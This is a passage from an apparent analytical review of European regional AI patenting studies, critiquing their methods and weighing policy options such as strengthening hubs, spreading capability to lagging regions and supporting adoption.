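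Their finding that long-standing AI patenters produce fewer new patents than newcomers looks less secure. The variable behind it is associated with about 90% fewer new patents. It should mark roughly the half of the sample with the longest record in AI, but it marks 87% of the observations. If those include years before a company's first AI patent, when its count was zero by definition, that alone could produce a large negative effect.

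Igna and Venturini used the same data to test whether knowledge passes between firms. For each company, they added up the patents of every other applicant, each divided by its distance in kilometres. An applicant with 500 patents 10 km away therefore counts as much as one with 5,000 patents 100 km away. If AI knowledge spread to nearby firms, companies close to other AI patenters should have filed more AI patents, but Igna and Venturini found no statistically significant link.

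Patents held by nearby public research institutions and individual inventors had no significant effect either. Only the ICT patents of nearby businesses had a significant effect, and that result depended on a single company. Cutting off the effect beyond 50 or 100 km gave similar results.

This counts against the knowledge version of agglomeration, though not decisively. Patents are a poor measure of what public laboratories know, because their researchers mainly publish papers. The test also doesn't measure the benefit of a shared pool of engineers. Still, the strongest predictors of a company's AI patents are its own past AI and ICT patents, which fits the large-firm explanation better than the idea that firms and laboratories in a region learn from each other.

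### Estimating the effect of public research money

Governments could also have created the hubs by paying for research. Comparing budgets with patents cannot test this, because governments may choose regions based on how strong they already are. The money would look more effective than it is if they favour strong regions, and less effective if they favour weak ones.

Evgenidis and colleagues tried to get round this problem. Their measure of public research is the government sector's research spending in each region, apart from that of universities and businesses. They estimated how it affects AI patents in the following year:

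log(AI patents per head) = β × log(public research per head, year before) + region effect + year effect + controls

The region effect removes the influence of permanent features of a region, such as a famous university. The year effect removes changes common to all of Europe. Both quantities are in logarithms, so β is an elasticity. It is the percentage change in AI patents that goes with a 1% change in public research.

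They then needed an instrument, something that changes public research for reasons unrelated to a region's prospects in AI. They chose national spending on defence research, which depends largely on wars and international tension:

instrument = public sector's share of the region's jobs in 2002 × national defence research spending per head, year before

Suppose the public sector employs 40% of workers in one region and 20% in another in the same country. When the government spends more on defence research, the instrument rises twice as much in the first region. If that region's public research and AI patents also rise more, the method attributes the extra patents to the extra research.

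The last column of the table shows each elasticity's effect on a region with 200 AI patents that doubles its public research. With an elasticity of 0.27, for example, patents rise by a factor of 2^0.27, or 1.21.

| Method | Elasticity | Standard error | AI patents after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instrument | 0.05 | 0.03 | 207 |
| Instrument | 0.27 | 0.07 | 241 |
| Instrument, allowing for last year's AI patents | 0.21 | 0.08 | 231 |
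| The same, with economic controls | 0.18 | 0.09 | 227 |

The main estimate uses 3,136 observations, equivalent to about 170 regions with complete data. Its margin of error runs from 219 to 265 patents. The lower figure of 0.21 comes from a version of the model in which each year's patents can raise the next year's, so it measures only the first-year effect and does not imply a smaller long-run effect. If the extra spending continues, the effect builds up to 0.21 / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.31, where 0.32 is the estimated effect of last year's patents.

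### Whether the defence instrument works

The method is valid only if defence research affects AI patents solely through the public research that the team measured. That assumption is doubtful because, as Evgenidis and colleagues note, private firms in France and the United Kingdom often do publicly funded research under defence contracts. Such work would add to AI patents without appearing in the government sector's research spending.

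The classifier makes the problem worse, because most of its AI examples concern computer vision or speech recognition, which armed forces use for surveillance and communications. Suppose a rise in defence spending increases a region's public research by 4.3% and its AI patents by 1.16%. The estimated effect of public research is then 1.16 divided by 4.3, or 0.27. If half of the extra patents came from companies with defence contracts, the true effect would be 0.135. Repeating the analysis without vision and speech patents, or without defence suppliers, would show how much this matters.

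The regional part of the instrument is also imprecise, because it uses public-sector employment as a proxy for military employment and so also counts teachers, nurses and civil servants. A capital city with many ministries would have high exposure even without any defence laboratories, and might gain AI patents for reasons unrelated to defence.

Evgenidis and colleagues report a Sargan test, which checks whether several instruments give consistent answers. The test cannot be run with one instrument for one variable, because there is only one answer and nothing to compare it with. It is therefore unclear how they obtained the p-values in their table, which range from 0.27 to 0.97.

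The reported F-statistics, which measure the instrument's strength, also seem inconsistent with a single instrument. With only one, the F-statistic should equal the square of the ratio of its coefficient to its standard error. In the main estimate that is (0.43 / 0.09)², or about 23, but the table gives 67. With all the controls it is about 6, below the usual minimum of 10, but the table gives 38. A second instrument that the paper does not describe would explain both the F-statistics and the Sargan test. A different way of calculating standard errors could explain only the F-statistics. Even a proper Sargan test would offer little reassurance if both instruments came from defence spending, because they would share the same flaw.

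Evgenidis and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.05 and 0.27 to errors in the data on public research, since such errors tend to hide real effects. Some data were missing, and the team estimated up to 34% of a region's values from neighbouring years. But to shrink 0.27 to 0.05 on their own, errors would have to make up about 80% of the variation that the model uses. The same kind of gap would appear if governments directed money to weak regions, or if defence contracts led directly to AI patents.

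The effect was also stronger in later years, falling just short of statistical significance between 2003 and 2014 but reaching it from 2015. Public research may have become more useful as deep learning spread, though the team reports no test of whether the early and late effects differ. Public research probably raises AI patenting somewhat, but 0.27 is closer to an upper estimate than a central one for the effect in the following year.

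### Whether public research could have created the hubs

Even with an elasticity of 0.27, public research would explain little of the gap between hubs and other regions. If a hub has 1,000 AI patents and another region of the same population has 200, doubling public research in both would raise the hub to 1,206 and the other region to 241. The hub's share of their combined patents would stay at 83%, and the gap would grow from 800 patents to 965. Raising public research by the same percentage across Europe would likewise leave every region's share unchanged.

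For public research alone to produce a fivefold difference in AI patents, the hub would need about 390 times as much of it as the other region, since 5^(1/0.27) is roughly 390. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. Decades of investment in laboratories could also matter more than yearly changes in budgets, but the model's region effects absorb any such permanent advantage, so the study cannot measure it.

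### Where the EU's AI money went

European funding is a separate source of public money, and its geography is well documented. *EU-funded investment in Artificial Intelligence and regional specialization* (Marques Santos, Molica and Torrecilla Salinas, 2024) searched project titles and descriptions for AI terms. It found €7.96 billion of AI funding in the 2014–2020 budget period, an estimated 7% of all AI investment in the EU.

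The money came from Horizon 2020, which awarded research grants by competition, and from cohesion policy, which reserved money for regions according to their needs. The table gives average AI funding per head, adjusted for price differences.

| Type of region | Horizon 2020 | Cohesion policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More developed | 14.6 | 4.2 | 18.8 |
| In transition | 4.6 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Less developed | 3.6 | 23.1 | 26.7 |

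More developed regions received four times as much per head from Horizon 2020, but less developed regions received more in total. This is compatible with the main finding of Marques Santos and colleagues, that more developed regions specialise more in AI funding, because specialisation means AI's share of a region's EU money, not the amount. For example, a poor region that receives €1,000 per head and spends 2% of it on AI spends €20 per head on AI. A rich region that receives €200 per head and spends 8% of it on AI spends €16 per head, but is four times as specialised.

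Across 235 regions, AI's share of EU funding was higher where incomes were higher, where more people worked in ICT services and where inventors had already filed more patents of all kinds. It was also higher in regions that had named AI as a priority in their innovation strategies. The regional characteristics date from 2014, before most of the funding arrived, so the funding appears to have followed existing strengths. A simple comparison of AI funding with AI patents would therefore overstate the effect of the funding.

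EU funding is unlikely to have created the hubs. Paris and Munich already led in the patent data ending in 2013. Poland received the most AI funding, €1.38 billion, followed by Spain with €1.16 billion, yet neither has a region among the twenty largest holders of AI patents. Cohesion money also paid for training and for adopting existing AI systems, which would rarely lead to patents.

### Which explanations the data can separate

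Five regions account for much of the concentration in the larger patent count, and all five have strong ICT industries, large companies and big cities. Comparing so few regions with so much in common cannot show how much each feature contributes to their lead. Adding the other regions helps explain why some patent a little and others nothing, but it does much less to explain why these five are so far ahead.

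Patent records name every applicant, so researchers can use them to tell a region that depends on one company from a cluster of many. Removing the largest company from each region and ranking the regions again would show which hubs remain. The records also show when inventors change employers and which earlier patents each new patent cites, so researchers could use them to distinguish the effects of a shared workforce from those of knowledge spreading between companies.

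Changes at a large company would be even more informative. Nokia sold its phone business in 2014. If agglomeration explains Helsinki's AI patenting, Nokia's former engineers should soon have filed AI patents for other employers in the area. If the region depended on Nokia alone, those employers should have gained little. Helsinki's AI patent count in 2021 was 28% above its long-run average, so AI patenting there did not collapse, but Nokia kept its network business and may have filed many of those patents itself.

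The effect of public research money is harder to isolate. Researchers can compare yearly changes in budgets and patents, but they need an instrument, something that changes public research budgets without also changing the funding companies get to invent. In Stockholm and Helsinki, the ICT and large-firm explanations may be impossible to separate if Ericsson and Nokia own most of the ICT patents and most of the AI patents.

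## Judging what the concentration means for regional economies and policy

A hospital in a region with no AI patents can still buy a tumour detector invented in Eindhoven, and its patients benefit as much as Eindhoven's do. But the region misses out on the engineers' salaries and any start-ups and further inventions the work leads to. The profits go to the patent's owner, who may not be based in Eindhoven either. How much a region loses by not patenting AI therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit comes from using it and how much stays near the inventors.

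### Invention, exposure and use

Buarque, Casas and colleagues used six indicators to compare AI across the EU's NUTS-2 regions. Two measure exposure, meaning how closely the tasks in a region's jobs match what AI systems can do. A highly exposed job may change a lot without disappearing.

| Indicator | What it measures | Pattern across regions |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | Patent families at the EPO, 1980–2019 | Concentrated |
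| AICI | How far AI connects to the region's other technologies | Concentrated |
| Research-based exposure | Match between jobs and the abilities that AI researchers test | Widespread |
| Expectation-based exposure | Match between jobs and near-term AI applications | Widespread |
| Use by workers | Workers' own reports of using AI | Widespread |
| Adoption by firms | Eurostat figures on companies that use AI | Concentrated |

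Jobs exposed to AI are mostly professional, technical, managerial and financial. They are common across northern and central Europe, well beyond the patenting hubs. Many workers in these jobs already use AI, often before their employer has any plan for it. Buarque, Casas and colleagues call the difference between exposure to AI and firms' productive use of it an "implementation gap", and attribute it to obstacles inside organisations and institutions.

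Part of the gap may come from how the indicators count AI use. An accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot counts as an AI user, but her employer may report that the company doesn't use AI.

Adoption is also much less concentrated than patenting. Salas Fumás (2026), in *AI diffusion in the EU*, reports that the share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.6% in 2021 to around 20% in 2025. The share was above 35% in Scandinavia and below 10% in parts of southern and eastern Europe. But most regions with hardly any AI patents still have some firms that use AI. Big cities may be ahead of the rest of their countries, according to early evidence in Oxford Economics' *The North–South regional divide in AI adoption* (2026).

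Buarque, Casas and colleagues also compared the indicators with regional income, education and trade:

- **Income.** Regions with a higher GDP per head score higher on all six indicators.
- **Education.** Regions with better-educated populations have much more exposure, but the link with patents and adoption by firms is weaker.
- **Trade openness.** Regions that trade more have fewer AI patents and less exposure.

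These are correlations, and each has several possible explanations. Rich regions can afford more research, but successful technology companies also make regions rich. The weaker result for education suggests that graduates do not produce AI patents without companies to employ them, as Buarque, Casas and colleagues point out.

They interpret the trade result as a sign that Europe's AI economy depends on services and knowledge rather than on exporting manufacturers. That is hard to reconcile with Santarlasci and colleagues' finding that manufacturers hold almost half of the EU's AI patents. The result could instead reflect regions that import parts, assemble them and export the product. Such regions trade a great deal, but their companies may do most of their research elsewhere.

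Buarque, Casas and colleagues warn that AI will widen regional gaps if governments leave it to the market. But they use indicators of where AI is, which cannot show whether the gaps are growing. Whether the gaps grow depends on what happens in a region after it acquires AI knowledge.

### Whether AI patents go with other inventions

The best evidence comes from the 2026 study by D’Alessandro and colleagues, which found that regions with more AI patents also patent more in other fields. Each of its 1,473,330 observations is one technology class in one region over four years, between 1986 and 2021. The model predicts the number of patents from the region's situation in the previous four years:

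expected patents = exp(a × relatedness density + b × log of AI stock + c × relatedness density × log of AI stock + controls)

The model excludes AI patents from the patents it predicts, so it does not use AI patents to predict AI patents. It also controls for permanent differences between regions and between technologies, and for changes common to all of Europe.

The estimate of *b* is 0.206, so for a technology of average relatedness density, doubling a region's AI stock is associated with 15% more patents (2^0.206 = 1.15). The margin of error runs from 10% to 21%. An average region with 4.4 patents in a class would have about 5.1.

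The table shows how this figure changes in other versions of the model.

| Version | Estimate of *b* | Extra patents when the AI stock doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.206 | 15% |
| Without the 20 classes where AI is most common | 0.211 | 16% |
| Without ICT patents, allowing for the region's ICT stock | 0.138 | 10% |
| The same with more controls, 1986–2005 only | 0.073 | 5% (not significant) |
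| The same with more controls, 2006–2021 only | 0.233 | 18% |
| Only the most-cited 5% of patents | 0.258 | 20% |

Controlling for ICT removes about a third of the effect, so some of the apparent benefit of AI comes from computing in general. In the early period, the estimates cannot separate the effect of AI from that of computing. The later estimate is larger and persists with all the controls, which fits the idea that AI became useful in more fields as it matured.

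D'Alessandro and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the extra patents. If a region opened a large technical university in 2006, its AI patents and its patents on engines, drugs and machine tools could all rise over the next ten years, even if AI contributed nothing to the others. The model removes the constant influence of an existing university, but not the effect of a new one. Controls for research spending and high-tech jobs deal with part of this problem.

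### Whether AI frees regions from their past

The estimate of *c* is negative (−0.00184), which means relatedness matters less in regions with more AI knowledge. The table gives the increase in patents associated with ten more percentage points of relatedness density.

| Region's AI stock (patent families, approximate) | Extra patents |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32% |
| 18 (typical) | 27% |
| 130 | 23% |
| 2,900 (the largest) | 16% |

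AI seems to make a region less dependent on its existing expertise, but even with the largest AI stock in the data, a region still does much better in technologies close to that expertise.

D'Alessandro and colleagues suggest that AI helps inventors search through unfamiliar fields and find combinations they would otherwise miss. For example, a paint company with no history in batteries could use machine learning to screen battery materials.

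A region's size could produce the same result. Regions with large AI stocks tend to be big and varied, and a company in Munich can hire a specialist in almost anything, whether or not AI is involved. D'Alessandro and colleagues controlled for the ICT stock, but they did not test whether it also weakens the effect of relatedness. If ICT patents, or patents of all kinds, weakened it just as much, the result would be little evidence of an effect specific to AI.

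They could also add a separate effect for every region in every period, to absorb events such as the new university. They could then no longer estimate *b*, because a region has only one AI stock in each period, but they could still estimate *c*, because relatedness differs between technologies.

### Whether the gap widens or narrows

These results suggest that gaps between regions could either widen or narrow. They could widen because the benefits go to regions that have AI stocks, and a few hubs have most of those stocks. They could narrow because AI helps most in technologies far from a region's existing strengths, and lagging regions have few strengths to build on.

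To see which effect is larger, suppose a hub has 10,000 patents outside AI and an average relatedness density of 40%, while a lagging region has 100 such patents and a density of 10%. In the model, doubling the AI stock raises patenting by 13% in the hub and 17% in the lagging region.

| | Hub | Lagging region | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Both double their AI stock | 11,300 | 117 | 97 |
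| Only the hub doubles it | 11,300 | 100 | 113 |
| Only the lagging region doubles it | 10,000 | 117 | 85 |

If both regions double their AI stock, the ratio between them hardly changes, but the gap grows from 9,900 patents to 11,183. Which regions add to their AI stock therefore matters much more than how much AI helps with unfamiliar technologies.

Evgenidis and colleagues, who count AI patents broadly, find that patenting in 2021 was further above its long-run average outside the twenty leading regions than inside them. This suggests that the gap is narrowing slowly, but the evidence covers only one year and relies on a doubtful filter for identifying AI patents. D'Alessandro and colleagues do not estimate separate effects for rich and poor regions, and they leave the question of widening gaps to future research.

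The evidence on green technology is more specific and less encouraging for newcomers. Cicerone and co-authors studied 69 classes of environmental technology in the EU's small NUTS-3 regions from 1982 to 2017. They asked whether a region with more AI knowledge was more likely to specialise in each class (an RTA above 1).

On average, regions with larger AI stocks were less likely to specialise in a given technology. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest AI stock in the data, an increase of 0.1 went with a fall of nearly 3.8 percentage points in the chance of specialising. In regions that already specialised in the technology, the same increase went with a rise of nearly five points. The proposed explanation is that AI needs data that only regions with experience in the technology, such as wind turbines or waste sorting, have.

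They also found that AI strengthened the effect of relatedness, the opposite of the general result. Green technology may be unusual, but the two studies also measured different things. Specialisation depends on green patents' share of a region's total, so a region can produce more green patents and still lose its specialisation. Suppose green patents make up 8% of the European total, and a region has ten among its 100 patents. Its RTA is 1.25. If AI helps the region grow to 160 patents, 12 of them green, its RTA falls to 0.94 and it no longer counts as specialised. Counting green patents in the same regions would show how much of the conflict comes from measuring shares.

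### Start-ups

In *The Knowledge Spillover Theory of Entrepreneurship and Innovation (KSTE+I) Approach*, D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli (2024) tested whether AI knowledge also leads to new companies. They counted 19,655 firms, across 287 regions, that applied for a patent in any field in the year they were founded. They compared the number founded in each region each year between 2000 and 2020 with the region's AI stock per 100,000 inhabitants a year earlier.

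The study concludes that AI knowledge promotes start-ups in AI-related industries but not in others. The AI-related industries are the ten whose companies most often own AI patents, including electronics, machinery, cars, software and finance. The table shows the effect of ten more AI patent families per 100,000 people, calculated with the study's simplest model. That is a large increase, because the study's data include only about six AI patent families per 100,000 Europeans in total.

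| | AI-related industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.0104 | 0.0100 |
| Standard error | 0.0034 | 0.0062 |
| Change in patenting start-ups | +11% | +10% |
| Margin of error | +4% to +19% | −2% to +25% |

The two effects are almost the same size. The second is estimated less precisely, so it is not statistically significant, but that is no evidence that it is zero. The study therefore does not establish that the benefit stops at AI-related industries.

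Another measure in the study, AI's share of the region's digital patents, points more clearly to a difference between industries. When that share rises by one percentage point, patenting start-ups increase by about 1.9% in AI-related industries and 0.5% in the others. The published version, *The KSTE + I approach and the advent of AI technologies* (2026), keeps the original conclusion.

ICT is again a possible cause, because regional AI and ICT stocks were so closely correlated (0.71) that the team did not put both into one model. The study also counted only start-ups that had applied for a patent, which leaves out most new software companies and probably much of London's large AI sector.

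### Jobs and wages

The evidence on regional employment is weaker. Evgenidis and colleagues write that regions with more AI patent families tend to have stronger employment growth, with gains of around 2%. They cite *Drivers of employment dynamics of AI innovators*, by Damioli and colleagues, which, judging by its title, is about companies that innovate in AI. A company can grow by hiring from its neighbours without adding to regional employment, so the 2% figure is a poor guide to what a region would gain.

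Research on innovation in general, reported in idw's *Innovation Creates Jobs but Can Increase Inequality* (2025), suggests that regional employment grows most when innovation is spread over several fields, and less when research is concentrated in a few. If this also holds for AI, a region would gain more jobs from applying AI across its industries than from a single AI laboratory.

Guarascio, Reljic and Stöllinger (2024), in *Diverging paths*, sorted EU regions into four groups by features such as industry, research capacity and skills. They argue that regions with strong innovation systems may gain jobs as AI complements what they already do, while peripheral regions fall further behind. They reached this prediction by reasoning and did not estimate the future effects. Casas, Christou and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Regional Disparities*, are developing a model of the EU's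 regional economies that could quantify them.

The evidence on how regions divide their income is better. In *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) found that when AI patenting doubles, the labour share (the part of a region's income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital) falls by 0.5% to 1.6%. That would lower the average share from 52% to between 51.2% and 51.7%.

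Minniti and colleagues estimate that AI has reduced the labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points overall, a small effect so far. High- and medium-skilled workers lose most, mainly through lower wages. For low-skilled workers, a small rise in employment partly offsets lower wages.

Workers' total earnings can rise even when the labour share falls. If a region's income grows from €100 billion to €102 billion while the labour share falls from 52% to 51.5%, workers' income rises from €52 billion to about €52.5 billion. But the result means that a hub's residents may gain less from AI patents than its companies do, especially if the companies' shareholders live elsewhere.

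### Four policy positions

Economists who agree on where AI patenting is concentrated disagree about what governments should do, largely because they assume different causes. The table sets out four positions. Governments can combine them, but would have to fund them from the same budgets.

| Position | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen existing hubs | Hubs lead because inventors and firms gain from being close together, and other regions eventually benefit | Without its largest company, a typical hub patents no more than other regions of its size |
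| Spread capability to lagging regions | These regions lack skills, money or experience that policy can supply | Regions that received AI funding patent no more afterwards than similar regions without it |
| Link hubs to regions with expertise in an application | AI invention needs a hub, but its knowledge can travel through partnerships | Regions that work with hubs do no better than similar regions that don't |
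| Support adoption instead of invention | Most of the benefit comes from using AI, wherever it was invented | Similar firms adopt less AI, or gain less from it, when they are far from its inventors |

The case for strengthening hubs rests on scale. Europe has few AI patents compared with China or the United States, and dividing a limited budget among more than 200 regions could leave every laboratory too small to compete. Lotti and Nobile recommend supporting regions with global potential to drive competitiveness and "knowledge diffusion".

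There is little evidence for that diffusion. Igna and Venturini found no significant benefit to companies from nearby AI patents, and if knowledge hardly reaches nearby companies, it is unlikely to reach other regions unaided. Funding for hubs may also pay large companies for research they would have done anyway.

Supporters of **spreading capability** can point to the link between a region's stock of AI patents and its other patents. D'Alessandro and colleagues want governments to promote AI especially in "trapped" regions, which struggle to attract AI investment on their own. Their model also allows a rough comparison with the hub strategy. Suppose a small region has ten AI patents and 200 others, and a hub has 1,000 AI patents and 20,000 others. Ten more AI patents would go with about 31 extra non-AI patents in the small region and 41 in the hub.

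| | Small region | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 10 → 20 | 1,000 → 1,010 |
| Other patents | 200 → 231 | 20,000 → 20,041 |
| Increase in other patents | 15% | 0.2% |

If ten AI patents cost the same in a hub and a small region, and the correlation is causal, spreading the money would cost Europe little in total and transform the small region. But a region without an ICT base would probably have to spend far more per patent, because it lacks the engineers and companies that a hub already has.

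Lotti and Nobile support hubs but also want help for first-time innovators, such as tax incentives and cheaper access to patents. In Italy, the average firm is now more than 14 years old when it first patents. Helping first-time innovators may suit lagging regions better than trying to build a hub from nothing. Researchers could test this using Marques Santos and colleagues' map of EU AI funding by region, comparing AI patenting before and after the funding in similar regions that received different amounts.

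Buarque, Casas and colleagues favour funding networks that connect AI laboratories with regions that specialise in fields such as farming, health services or climate protection, rather than copying Silicon Valley everywhere. A laboratory in Paris, for example, has AI engineers but lacks the data and practical problems found in an olive-growing region. *Why Europe’s fragmented AI geography may be an advantage* (2026) similarly argues that Europe's scattered expertise could be a strength in applied AI.

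The green technology result supports this position, since AI helped regions that already had expertise in the field. It also suggests that links to a hub would do little for regions without a speciality. The main danger is that the hub keeps most of the gains. If four engineers in Paris and one agronomist in Andalusia invent a crop monitor for a Paris company, the patent, the profits and most of the jobs stay in Paris. Funders could make shared ownership or local jobs a condition of their grants.

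The argument for **supporting adoption** is that far more firms can use AI than can invent it. A furniture maker with 40 employees will probably never file an AI patent, but it might cut waste by using AI to plan its orders. Buarque, Casas and colleagues recommend helping such companies with management, digital infrastructure and training, so that workers' informal experiments become part of how the company operates. An August 2026 analysis of EU firms supports the emphasis on skills and management. It found that a lack of suitable data, expertise or compatible technology had become a bigger obstacle to adoption, and costs a smaller one.

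Adoption can still depend on nearby invention. D'Alessandro and colleagues cite research that firms in AI-producing hubs adopt AI at higher rates, perhaps because they copy their neighbours. If distance from inventors slows adoption even among firms of the same size, industry and skill level, regions without AI patents miss out on faster adoption as well as the inventors' salaries. For most of these regions, however, investing in adoption looks safer than investing in invention, because adoption needs neither a large ICT base nor a leading company, and the workers who would use AI are already there.
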